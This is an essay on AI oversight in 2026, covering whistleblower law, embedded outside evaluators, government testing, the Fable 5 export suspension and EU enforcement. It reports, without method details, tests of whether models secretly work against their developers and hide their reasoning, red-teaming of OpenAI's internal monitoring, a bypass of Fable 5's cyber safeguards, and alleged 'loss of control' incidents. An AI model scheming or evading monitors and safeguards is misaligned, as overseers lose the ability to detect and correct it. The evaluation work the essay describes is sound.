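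Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has protected employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and normally inform officers and directors every quarter.

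An employee must first show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This partly addresses the problem of proof that Sayidali and colleagues describe.

The statute's protections have considerable limits. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so an objection to adult mode would probably not qualify. Most staff outside safety roles lack this protection, though California's general whistleblower law covers them if they report lawbreaking. The statute protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but it does not list journalists, hospitals or outside evaluators.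 Balesni's conversation with a board member might count as a protected report, but Korbak's messages to METR probably would not.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would also protect contractors and cover reports that a company had failed to respond to a specific danger. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending in November.

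### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to control what their staff disclose. A leaked design could help a foreign government or a careless rival build the same model. It could also spread a dangerous technique. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has worried publicly about starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

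Some dissenters at OpenAI wanted more secrecy. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that, since before ChatGPT's launch, staff had complained to executives and the board that too many people could see technical details. In this case, listening to employees would also have protected the company's secrets.

Confidentiality and safety disclosure conflict when the secret itself is the safety problem. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. This tells employees what they may share. But Balesni and Korbak feared that a new architecture would make models harder to monitor, and an evaluator who isn't allowed to know about the design could miss the danger. A developer could let staff tell evaluators how much of a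 model's reasoning remains readable, and give them evidence to check it, without explaining how the design works.

Confidentiality is no reason for a developer to keep an employee's objection from its own board, whose members can already see the company's secrets. Before a major release, the directors could read recorded dissents alongside any outside objections and speak to the dissenters without executives present.

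## Outside evaluators and governments at the point of release

Outside evaluators do not rely on the developer's managers for promotion, so they can contradict those managers more safely than employees can. But they see only what the developer shows them, and they often need its permission to publish. Governments depend less on the developer's goodwill, and a few can stop a release.

| Outside body | What it can see | What it can publish | What it can stop |
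|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, with exceptions | Its findings, after narrow redactions | Nothing |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Models, records and staff that OpenAI agrees to for each project | Their findings, after OpenAI has removed confidential information | Nothing |
| UK and US government institutes | Whatever developers agree to share | Whatever they agree with the developer | Nothing |
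| US Commerce Department | What developers and other agencies give it | As much or as little as it chooses | Foreign nationals' access, through export controls |
| European Commission | Documents, and the model itself, on demand | Its decisions, without trade secrets | A model's availability in the EU |

### What Amodei and Altman promised

Until recently, outside testers mostly received a model shortly before its release and worked under restrictive terms. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to a version without safeguards and to the model's unedited reasoning (METR, 2026). But METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report, so readers have to trust that OpenAI did not use this power to soften it.

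On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access to a developer's systems, records or staff. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, he said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Sam Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access".

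Six days after Amodei's proposal, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, set out what such access should involve. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. The developer does not own them, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find.
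2. Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the board directly. Redactions are limited in time and purpose.
4. The developer does not retaliate against unflattering findings, for example with a lawsuit, and the evaluators' funding survives them.
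5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff.

Some signatories run organisations that would do this work, so they stand to gain if developers have to admit more evaluators. But the conditions would also restrain evaluators, since an evaluator hoping for other contracts from a developer would not meet the first condition. None of the five conditions gives evaluators power over a release, and the letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to wider oversight.

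### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. Its assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies how AI systems behave, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model as it works.

| | The forum's minimum | OpenAI's first phase | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Private conversations with relevant employees | In Apollo's case, employees OpenAI has approved; assessors can ask for others | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
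| Internal messages | The same systems as comparable senior staff | No access to Slack, the company's messaging tool | Internal systems roughly like those of the risk assessment teams |
| Publication | The evaluator decides, subject to brief and narrow redactions | After OpenAI removes confidential information | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions |
| Disagreement | Evaluators can publish it | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | METR can publicly dispute a redaction |

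Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will test whether training has rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, whether such behaviour appears under demanding tests, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. An evaluator who can see the training records is much better placed to answer these questions than one with three days and a finished model.

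The other projects are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, although it had also asked to investigate internal incidents. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A second Transluce project, planned for early 2027, would look at how test results inform release decisions. Until then, no assessor is likely to find out who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra or on what advice.

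The restriction on staff is the most serious. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Two employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in. Employees in their position could not take the same warning to Apollo without OpenAI knowing, and after the dismissals in October, few would want their names passed to management.

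Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can obtain official statements about things they have learned informally. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

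OpenAI's reply is a fair defence of a first attempt, but it does not explain why the terms differ from Altman's promise. An employee does not normally need approval to talk to a colleague. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI links the programme to a later and weaker commitment, the White House Accord, under which it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls".

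Outside testers can still produce useful findings with narrow access. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Such work helps a company that wants better safeguards, even if it never gives the testers access to its Slack.

The assessors' own interests also matter. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes the company as a public benefit corporation that offers a tool for monitoring AI agents, so a developer it investigates could also become a customer. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire turned it down. METR is a non-profit that had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, which should help it withstand a dispute with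 any one developer.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic was slow to accept Amodei's principle in its own negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and they discussed having employees watch the embedded teams. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

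Ten days later Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about its risks, incidents or practices.

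These terms come close to the forum's conditions, but they apply to only one organisation. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

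Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the evaluators learn how its models work. Inexperienced evaluators may well misread a result, but Anthropic could correct any errors by commenting on a draft, without having the power to block the report. The arrangement also gives new evaluators a reason to soften their criticism. SecureBio, for example, is writing its report knowing that Anthropic will consider giving it more access after the current review.

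According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits what METR can see. But METR needs Anthropic's permission to stay, whereas a bank cannot remove its inspectors, who work for an authority that can order it to change its behaviour.

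METR has been willing to criticise a company that gave it access. After reviewing a section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected in part to Anthropic's reliance on a small staff survey, whose results it thought revealed little about the overall risk. METR could hardly have made that criticism without access to the evidence.

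METR published its review in May, about three months after the report's date. Its review of the same section in the August report followed on 5 November, again after more than two months. Such reviews can improve the next report, but a launch may happen before anyone reads them. Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models later in November, although the timing alone does not show that METR's review influenced the decision. To influence a particular release, METR would need a deadline before the launch and a promise from Anthropic to wait for its answer.

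Developers have some reason to worry about access this deep. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but an organisation with access to several developers is an attractive target. That risk justifies strict security for evaluators, and perhaps a rule that they examine the most sensitive files only on the developer's premises, but it does not justify letting developers control evaluators' conclusions.

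### Experts and representatives

Even with perfect access, METR could not represent those at risk, such as hospitals and software maintainers, because they did not choose it and cannot replace it. The UK AISI argues that outside evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluators are independent and have no conflicts of interest. That is a good reason to believe an evaluator's findings, but not to treat the evaluator as a representative of those at risk.

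Suppose METR concludes that a model has a 2% chance of enabling a serious attack on hospitals within a year. A hospital association could not make that estimate itself and would otherwise have to take the developer's word for it. But METR does not know how such an attack would affect each clinic and its patients, so a developer that hears only from METR may misjudge how much the risk matters. If it hears only from the hospitals, it may not know whether its model could enable the attack.

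Under the forum's second condition, developers should admit different viewpoints, but each organisation must have deep technical expertise, which would exclude most patients' groups. A developer could instead let such groups send questions to the evaluators. For example, a hospital association might ask whether the model can attack a particular records system, and the evaluator could publish an answer without describing the method of attack.

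### Government testing before release

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company was among the first to sign one. Both had "safety" in their names until 2025, when their governments renamed them to emphasise security or innovation. The two bodies can bring specialist and sometimes secret knowledge to questions about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots are further from their main work.

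Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides whether and when the institute gets access to a model, and can release it whatever the result. OpenAI could have launched GPT-6 Astra even if the UK institute had strongly objected. A developer would find it embarrassing to ignore a public warning from a government body, but this pressure depends on the institute being free to issue one.

In 2026 the White House also considered vetting frontier models before release, the plan that prompted Hatheway's article. Under a compulsory review, developers could not decline to submit a model. But if the reviewers could only report to other officials, the public would gain little beyond what voluntary testing already provides. If they could block a release, the review would need a published standard, a deadline and an appeals process, because otherwise a developer could not tell a security objection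 from a political one.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

The US government showed in June that it could interrupt a release without any such review. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The government orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
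| 26 June | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users around the world |

The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department, and describes it as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Anthropic complied through a general shutdown, which the order did not require.

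The government's reason is known mainly from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around the model's safeguards, and according to Greenberg Traurig, the company considered the problem narrow. The safeguards limited cyber tasks such as finding flaws in software, so the concern may have been serious. If it was, restricting access by nationality was a crude way to address it, since an American criminal could have used the same method.

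Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department ended the suspension after reviewing the security concerns. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* quotes Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Investors had warned that the freeze was helping Chinese competitors. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic repaired the safeguards, officials decided the danger was small, or officials yielded to commercial pressure.

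An elected government acted quickly against a company's commercial interest, which nobody else in this account had the power to do. In most other respects, the procedure was poor. It gave no hearing to hospitals that feared an attack and wanted to keep the suspension, or to foreign firms that used Fable 5 to repair software and opposed it. If the department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as seems likely, most of the Administrative Procedure Act did not apply, including its rules on public comment and judicial review.

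### Accords, audits and European law

Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls and to have an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. OpenAI's November programme suggests that it may still have some effect, although the companies interpret their own promises and can do so modestly.

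Illinois law now requires outside audits of frontier developers. California's legislators removed an audit requirement from Senate Bill 53 before passing it. An outside auditor, like an internal one, would check whether the company followed its own procedures, which would fill the gap thezvi identified in OpenAI's programme. But an audit against a vague safety framework will find few violations, and an auditor the company selects and pays has a reason to please it.

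The European Union has the clearest legal power to stop a model. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model in the EU or require the developer to withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can defend itself before the Commission decides and challenge the decision in the EU's courts afterwards.

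These safeguards make the European power easier to justify than the American order. But the Commission does not approve models in advance, so it might not act until customers are already using one. A recall also cannot retrieve published weights. Companies that build products on a model have a specific right to complain about its developer. A hospital that merely fears an attack can complain to a national authority, but this does not oblige anyone to delay a release.

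Courts can also hold a developer to account after the event. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI may be able to rebut these allegations, but a court, unlike an embedded evaluator, can compel it to produce documents and make executives testify under oath about who decided what.

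### Can a government authorise a release for the public?

A developer might argue that it need not consult anyone else once an elected government has agreed to a release. The argument has some force, because voters can remove a government and legislators can question it. The argument is strongest when a legislature has set a limit on risk and an agency applies that limit openly.

Few of the government actions of 2026 met that description. Lutnick's department had asked whether Fable 5 threatened national security, so his word "approve" does not show that the American public had accepted the model's risk. A model can pass that test and still leave small clinics with no time to repair their software. Officials who work in secret also give voters little to judge them by, so if the department approved a model carelessly, most people would find out only after an attack.

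Governments also depend on the companies they oversee. Developers have much of the evidence and many of the specialists, and governments want them to invest and to stay ahead of foreign rivals. A government that hopes a company will beat China has a motive to underestimate the risk of the company's models, much as the company does. This is a reason to prefer a regulator with a fixed procedure to private negotiation between ministers and executives, but it does not justify leaving the decision to the executives alone.

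The argument is weakest for people abroad. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, and attackers can use an American model against a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in Chicago. The June order treated foreigners only as a possible threat. The Commission can protect people in the EU, but its mandate ends there. A developer could partly make up for this by letting other countries' governments test its models, notifying them of releases, and accepting objections from hospital associations outside the United States. Australia's government, for example, might have asked useful questions about OpenAI's agents before one of them reached Medicare.
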